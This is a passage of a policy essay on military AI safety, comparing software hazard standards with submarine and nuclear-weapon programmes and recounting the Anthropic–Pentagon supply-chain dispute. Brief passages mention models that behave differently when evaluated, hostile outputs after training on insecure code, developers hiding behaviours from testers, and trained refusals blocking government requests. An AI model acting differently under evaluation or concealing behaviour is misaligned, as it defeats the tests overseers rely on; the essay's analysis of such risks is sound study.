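The hazards of a large language model are harder to list than those of a drone's software. A headquarters might use the model to summarise reports, translate intercepted messages and draft orders. Engineers can analyse each of these uses, but staff will keep finding new ones. The list of hazards is therefore never complete, and an official who signs it accepts only the risks that somebody identified.

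The likelihood rating is a bigger problem because, according to the standard, engineers cannot estimate software's chance of failure from past data as they can for a valve or a switch. The standard therefore uses a different test for software, outlined in a conference presentation, NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). Engineers classify software by how much control it has over a hazard, and must inspect it more closely the more control it has. When software could kill someone without any human action, they must examine its requirements, architecture, design and code.

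An engineer learns little about a neural network by reading its code, because the behaviour that matters comes from its weights. The classification also puts software that only informs a person's decision in the fourth of five control categories, where engineers don't have to examine the code even if a mistake could be fatal. That made sense when the advice was a temperature reading, but it makes less sense for a program that proposes targets to tired people, who tend to defer to it.

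Testing can replace some of the missing inspection, but it takes a lot of tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate p is no higher than the value that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. After 300 perfect tests, the model may still fail once in 100 uses. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 perfect tests under realistic conditions. Engineers can run that many text questions in a day, but not that many drone flights. They would also have to start again after retraining the model, since retraining can change any part of its behaviour. And the calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in service, whereas researchers have found that frontier models can often tell when someone is evaluating them.

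In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a June 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carol Kuntz reached a similar conclusion about the Pentagon as a whole. Kuntz traces the common errors to flaws in the training data, the workings of the algorithm and the way users interpret its results. The study found that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and does not appear to be developing them. Without such predictions, a commander can't know whether using an algorithm would win battles or comply with the laws of war.

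In early tests, Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). These figures are old and are probably a poor guide to the current version. But anyone who had tested that early version only in clear weather would have expected it to be twice as accurate in snow as it was.

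In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that the AI weapons it fielded were safe and reliable. The commission had in mind properly designed and tested systems. Its judgement is still reasonable for a drone that recognises trucks, but it is much harder to defend for a language model with no fixed list of uses.

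### Submarines

The US Navy runs one of the strictest safety programmes. On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice in the compressed-air system then probably stopped the crew from emptying the ballast tanks to surface. Before the voyage, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound, and about 14 percent of those tested were below standard.

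Within two months the Navy had started SUBSAFE, a programme that aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes cover fires, weapons and the reactor. To show that each part covered by SUBSAFE matches the drawings, a shipyard must produce hard evidence, such as a test record or a certificate for the metal, rather than a supervisor's assurance.

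The programme also splits authority. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate group of engineers has approved, and a third group checks that everyone followed the rules. This prevents a manager who is a year behind schedule from deciding alone that a weld is good enough.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received its SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and navigation must explain some of the improvement, but the change is so large and abrupt that SUBSAFE must also explain part of it.

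SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, depends on honest records. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. No submarine sank as a result, but the Navy's auditors were checking false numbers until the foundry discovered the falsification in 2017.

### Nuclear weapons

The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. A bomb must always explode when the president orders it and never otherwise, and American engineers have worked since the 1950s to prevent explosions the president has not ordered.

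A series of air crashes gave the Pentagon urgent reasons to limit the risk of accidental nuclear explosions. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium on the territory of friendly countries. In March 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a faulty part setting off a nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire.

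Nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion limit by testing, because that would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories relied on physics instead. They put "strong links" in the firing circuit, switches that stay open unless they receive a particular complex signal that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. They also added "weak links", parts that the weapon needs to explode and that fail at lower temperatures than the switches. A fire therefore disables the bomb before it destroys the switches.

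No one knows how to build a weak link into a language model. Engineers can put one around the model, for example by wiring a drone so that its software cannot release a weapon outside a fixed area. That would limit the damage from a bad decision outside the area, but not inside it.

Responsibility for nuclear weapons is also divided. Civilian laboratories under the Department of Energy design the weapons and certify them each year, while the armed forces operate them. The armed forces don't always do what the laboratories want. The new safety devices entered service in 1977, but the Air Force kept an older missile without them on alert bombers until 1990. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. The following year, largely over nuclear failures, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's two leaders, Michael Wynne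 and Michael Moseley, who had led its bid for cyberspace.

### Why these programmes worked

Both programmes gave people outside the project the power to refuse. Under Hegseth's June 2026 arrangement for drones, one manager buys them, writes their safety standards and oversees their tests. SUBSAFE would divide those jobs among three people.

Both also have a narrow technical aim that everyone can state, such as whether a submarine keeps the water out. The Pentagon could write a similar aim for some AI systems, such as "the drone never releases a weapon outside the area its commander has marked", but not for a language model that does many different jobs.

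The Navy's submarine safety program and the military's nuclear weapons safety reforms each followed accidents that nobody could deny. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy had to explain 129 deaths to the families. After bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in 1966 and 1968, the United States had to clean up contaminated soil in Spain and contaminated ice in Greenland. A targeting program's role in a mistaken strike is easier to deny, because the evidence is usually under rubble in an enemy country and the computer records are classified.

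Another difference makes the submarine comparison less encouraging. The people most at risk from a bad weld are the Navy's own crews, whose friends design, build and inspect submarines. A misidentified truck mainly puts foreign civilians at risk, and they have no such connection to the programme office. An armed force can therefore be sincerely strict about accidents that endanger its own members and careless about those that endanger foreign civilians.

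None of this is an argument against military domains themselves. The Navy, one of the oldest and most settled domain institutions in the United States, created the SUBSAFE safety program without giving up control of submarines.

### Principles, a directive and a race

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" meant the department would define each system's uses and test it for them, and "governable" meant people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. These aims are sensible, but they contain no numbers, unlike the limits for nuclear weapons.

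The principle of traceability calls for auditable methods and data and for staff who understand the technology. A military can't learn from a system's mistakes if it doesn't know whether it used the system. The principle has already proved difficult to apply. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* describes a man named Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in strikes that the military acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. He died during American attacks in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. According to Tech Policy Press, when asked about reported civilian deaths in Iraq that year, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

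In January 2023, the Pentagon issued a stricter document, a revision of its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an emergency. Designers must also ensure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

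In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected that the directive does not define that phrase and that federal law does not clearly forbid a weapon from killing people without real human control. The Pentagon can also rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. A more immediate gap is that the directive applies only to weapons. Maven proposes targets for people to approve, so the rules for autonomous weapons don't cover it, no matter how much its users rely on it.

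Independent testing of American weapons has become weaker. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to comply, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other people's work. He was right that the services carry out most of the tests, but the office's job was to tell the secretary and Congress when those tests were too easy, which the services are badly placed to do.

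The same article considers whether the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office could take over this role for AI systems. That office had started to develop clearer testing procedures when it lost staff to a buyout scheme and a return-to-office order. Some of the knowledge may be outside the government. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from the companies that own these systems to monitor the systems properly.

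The AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the bluntest of these documents, describes military AI as a race and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It sets a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board to remove obstacles, which may include testing and certification, and lets the board waive requirements that are not in law. The board could presumably waive MIL-STD-882E, which is Pentagon policy rather than law.

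Adopting AI slowly is a real risk, because an army whose drones fail to recognise enemy tanks will lose soldiers. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes the many obstacles to adoption in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Abou-Elias and Hartung reject the whole policy in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, but one can accept the strategy's premise that speed matters and still object to how it handles risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official accepts a particular risk after engineers have estimated it, whereas the strategy accepts an unmeasured risk in advance for every system.

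That might be a good trade-off for a program that drafts supply requests, where a phone call can fix a mistake, but it's a bad one for a program that proposes targets. A 30-day deadline is also too short for many of the tests described above, unless evaluators prepare them before the model comes out. The strategy doesn't prohibit this, and preparing a set of difficult military tests in advance would probably improve safety more than another statement of principles.

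### Did loose language displace strict standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, explain the Pentagon's weak standards differently. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups took over the vocabulary of safety engineering, gave the words vaguer meanings and so helped untested systems enter military use.

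Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific place. Someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case then shows whether the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the limit, which lets the developer decide what it has to prove. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, the term means a staged attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice, while AI companies use it to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

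They also object to testing a model's general ability instead of its fitness for a specific task. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no single test for all kinds of vehicles. Similarly, a good score on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model can translate an intercepted phone call in Arabic, a language in which they note such models have performed poorly.

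Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. On this view, an AI company that chooses its own thresholds is making a decision that belongs to elected governments.

They are right that the language can mislead. An official who hears that a model has a "safety case" may well assume that it has met a military standard when it has met only its developer's own. Their claim about how this language affected the Pentagon is much less well supported. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models. It tested general capabilities, then gave way to a unit devoted to rapid experimentation. This shows that the Pentagon failed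 to extend its old standards to a new technology, but not that new language replaced strict standards it already applied to that technology.

The Pentagon's later decisions also point to a different cause, its leaders' desire for speed. Hegseth's cuts hit the office that reviews tests of ships, missiles and aircraft, where nobody had redefined "safety". The January 2026 strategy does borrow the AI companies' word "alignment", but only to name a risk that the Pentagon is willing to take. Leaders who wanted speed would probably have overridden "hazard analysis" just as readily. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that vague terms are easier to dismiss, which is plausible but hard to prove.

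Khlaaf and Myers West's remedy also has a technical difficulty. They want the Pentagon to hold AI to its established thresholds, and they reproduce a safety engineering table whose strictest level permits between one failure in 10,000 uses and one in 100,000. Showing that a model meets even the looser end of that range would take 30,000 tests without a failure. If Kuntz is right, the Pentagon doesn't have the tools to show this for most battlefield conditions. Applying the old standard honestly would then mean keeping many AI systems out of service. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably welcome that, but it wouldn't provide a way to make the systems safe.

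They are also too quick to dismiss the AI companies' concerns as speculative. An engineer listing the hazards of a coding assistant would probably not have predicted the hostile answers that GPT-4o gave after it was trained on insecure code. Testing what a model can do has also been useful, for instance in revealing Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. The military needs both kinds of test. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* suggests combining them by having evaluators measure accuracy and speed and also check whether a model tends to recommend overly aggressive action.

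Their question about who sets the threshold remains a good one, and Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed an answer. Her bill would require evidence that AI systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. The early version of Maven would have failed this test, since it was 60 percent accurate and human operators were 84 percent accurate. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Analysts' mistakes vary from person to person, while a faulty program may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices. Even so, Slotkin's rule would be a large improvement on having no threshold.

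### The targeting hearing and the school in Minab

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that investigates but cannot pass bills, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes, and none from the Pentagon.

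Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time they have to step in. Human Rights Watch had gone further in June, calling in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

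Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI tools in the war with Iran and said that humans would always make the final decisions. In a video reported by KTVZ, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven was in use across the department and showed how it passes possible targets to commanders. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) puts the number of targets struck in the war at more than 13,000.

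It is much less clear how carefully people checked those targets. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. But many analysts would have worked at the same time, and planners may have studied some of the sites for years, so that rate doesn't measure how long a person spent on each target. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports a strike and AI that controls it. This is sound in principle, but it offers little protection if the person in charge only has time to agree.

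The worst known case happened on that first day, February 28, when missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. On September 19, three days after the hearing, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one of several causes.

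*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays more details from the American reports. The school site in Minab had once been a military facility, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.

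These details come mostly from unnamed officials describing a document the public can't read. In July, Just Security cited earlier reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Both accounts could be true, but they differ on where the blame lies. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, adds that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or any other AI system proposed the school as a target, or that a more accurate model would have prevented the strike.

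If the officials' account is right, system safety should catch this kind of failure. An engineer working through MIL-STD-882E would have listed "an outdated record reaches the target list" as a hazard and asked who was responsible for stopping it. Central Command's staff thought the software would stop it, while the software's maker thought that was someone else's job. No one outside the Pentagon knows whether anybody carried out such an analysis for Maven. On this evidence, Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the older discipline of system safety has much to offer, even for a system whose accuracy nobody can predict.

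Officials involved in the review said some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Phoenix reported that the government had still not said so publicly nearly seven months later. By contrast, the Navy had started SUBSAFE less than two months after the *Thresher* sank.

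## When a supplier sets limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data that the military put into Maven. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took nearly the opposite position and wanted a say in how the military used them. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

### A contract with two exceptions

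American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a good early relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon cleared the company to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

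The military had its own version of Claude, called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked the company to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.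 Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule these uses out. But mass surveillance is not always illegal. For example, US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could turn millions of such records into detailed accounts of people's lives.

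### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

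Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

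Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What the label was for

A supply-chain risk is usually a danger hidden in something the government buys. A foreign intelligence service might persuade a chip maker to build a secret way into a military radio, and the buyer might never find it. In 2010 Congress gave the secretary of defense the power to exclude such suppliers, and in 2018 it gave federal agencies a broader power. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic, which had to challenge the two actions in different courts.

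| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge struck the designation down on August 27, 2026 | Judges upheld it on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

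A designation stops the company from selling to the Pentagon for the systems it covers, and stops other contractors from using the company's products in their work on those systems. Those contractors can still use Claude for unrelated work, and the designation doesn't bind other agencies. Hegseth's February 27 announcement went much further, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commercial activity with the company.

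The label still damaged Anthropic's business outside defence. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about it, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested after the appeals ruling that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. That may be easier than proving that none of their defence work involves Claude.

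### The California ruling

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. She found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin found no record that any official had raised a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public.

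The technical case for the designation largely failed in court. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a later version. Lin answered that many vendors could do the same, that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

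She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, and Michael had kept negotiating. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, which the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use.

The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's checks when it made the designation. It had to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to six committees discussed none. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael wrote it instead, so he was judging how dangerous Anthropic was while negotiating a contract with it. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

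### The appeals ruling

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already signalled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They began with the text of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining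 to grant it. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive.

The majority then applied this to the way Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains the model to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic may be unable to access an installed copy, but the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the legal test is what the company does, not why it does it.

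They also relied on an incident from early 2026, when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Lin noted that before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

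The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because Anthropic could fall under a law about "any person" without being an "adversary" under a narrower one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on Hegseth's motive. Lin concluded that he had punished the company for its public statements, whereas Katsas and Rao concluded that he had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

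Judging by the evidence in Lin's order, the majority's account of the danger is the weaker part of its opinion. One refusal that the government cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two limits in dispute were contract terms that could not make Claude refuse anything. But the majority's reading of the statute is defensible, because Congress wrote "any person", and a commander whose software refuses an urgent request is in trouble whatever the developer's motives.

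Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system. Bot Mutiny reports that, in her view, the law does not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading does seem broad enough to cover a company that sells a program for 100 users and blocks the 101st, since that company has also controlled a product so as to deny its function.

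On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in effect in the meantime.

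### Safeguard or vulnerability

Anthropic and the majority described refusals trained into a model in opposite ways. The developer sees such a refusal as a safeguard, and the Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, supports that view because it favours removing hazards through design. But a military customer sees it as a part that could fail in combat and that an outside company can change.

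Both descriptions can be accurate. If a developer trains a model never to discuss how nerve agents work, that protects the public from a would-be poisoner, but it could also leave a medical unit without an answer when its soldiers have been exposed to a nerve agent.

Such a control endangers the customer mainly when the customer doesn't know about it. The medical unit can plan around a refusal that its evaluators found months earlier, perhaps by using another model, but not around one that the developer added secretly. The law was originally meant to catch hidden changes, whereas Anthropic's two limits were in a contract that the Pentagon had worked under for some time.

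The majority's test leaves out this difference, which creates a bad incentive. A developer gives the Pentagon grounds for a designation if it discloses where its model is unreliable and insists on a limit, but not if it knows about the same weakness and says nothing. Yet the majority's reasoning about new versions would apply to every developer, since they all influence their models through training.

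But Lin may have been too confident about testing. Evaluators find only the failures they look for, and a developer that wanted to hide a behaviour would know a good deal about how to hide it. The Pentagon is right to worry about this, but a supplier's acceptance of an "all lawful uses" clause does nothing to prevent it. Stricter tests of every supplier's models are justified.

### Who should decide

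The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary of defense, and Congress can forbid a use of force or refuse to fund it, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its products may support, a change of chief executive could alter what the armed forces can do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when the military depends on the product. Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could phone them for permission to make an exception, an arrangement that an officer facing a missile attack would have good reason to dislike.

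This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the hearing in May that a government unhappy with the model could simply not buy it. The Pentagon replied that it could still be using Claude without a direct contract, because other contractors build Claude into their products. That is a real problem, but Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules can deal with unwanted subcontractors and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the issue.

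Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how Claude fails, because it trained the model and has watched it fail in tests. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess the military. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum speed without claiming command of the air force. If Kuntz is right that the Pentagon lacks evaluation tools, it also has few means of checking Anthropic's limits for itself.

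The argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A limit based on unreliability should end once the model is reliable enough, and the two sides could agree in advance on how to test that. Anthropic did have one technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology, and an AI company has no special authority on that question. Even on weapons, Anthropic's knowledge has gaps because it cannot see how Claude performs in military use.

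### What other developers accepted

Anthropic was unusual in holding out, though it was not the first AI company to limit its military work. In 2018, after employee protests, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. The Pentagon found other contractors and did not label Google a risk. The industry then moved towards the military. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, the same as Anthropic's.

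OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounds much like what Anthropic had wanted. But the published terms allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not define the level of human judgment it requires, so that limit may not exclude much. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor at a very bad time for his own company, but the wording of OpenAI's terms does differ from what Anthropic had sought.

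Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But because their employers were willing to supply the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal could more easily affect which model the military used than what the military did with it. That willingness also makes the designation harder to justify as necessary, since Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from.

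### Would any critical supplier have met the same response?

Much of this dispute has little to do with treating AI as a military domain. Hegseth relied on purchasing laws that cover routers as well as language models. Suppliers in other fields have also set limits. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Armed forces dislike depending on any supplier that can refuse them. Party politics also played a part, as Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company" suggests.

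Securitization theory fits the episode better. Hegseth declared a threat to national security and claimed it was urgent, which let him act before hearing from the company. The courts were part of the audience he had to convince. Katsas and Rao largely deferred to his judgement, while Lin called it an "empty invocation of national security".

Domain framing may help explain why the Pentagon's demand is so broad. The "any lawful use" clause applies to every AI service the department buys, as though AI were a single field in which the military needs complete freedom of action. If officials had bought AI one tool at a time, they could have accepted Anthropic's limits for a document translation program, where the limits would rarely matter, and chosen a different model for drones.

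## Civilian oversight and the argument from rivalry

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it could not set rules for other developers. Civilian governments normally set those rules, and since early 2025 they have increasingly borrowed their reasoning about AI from defence. In this reasoning, the main dangers are enemies and criminals, and the worst outcome is a rival getting ahead.

### Two institutes change their names

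Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test the most capable models. They put the institutes in civilian departments and dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change around the time of the Munich Security Conference, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American one.

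| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | February 14, 2025 | June 3, 2025 |
| Would stop | Focusing on bias and freedom of speech | Holding back innovators with what Lutnick called censorship and regulation |
| Would keep | Research on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks | Voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
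| Would add | A team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and closer work with defence scientists | Tests of foreign models for hidden access and foreign influence, and opposition to foreign rules that burden US companies |

Kyle said the British institute's work would not change, and it mostly didn't. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims. The institute also kept studying how well chatbots change people's political views, which is not a traditional security subject.

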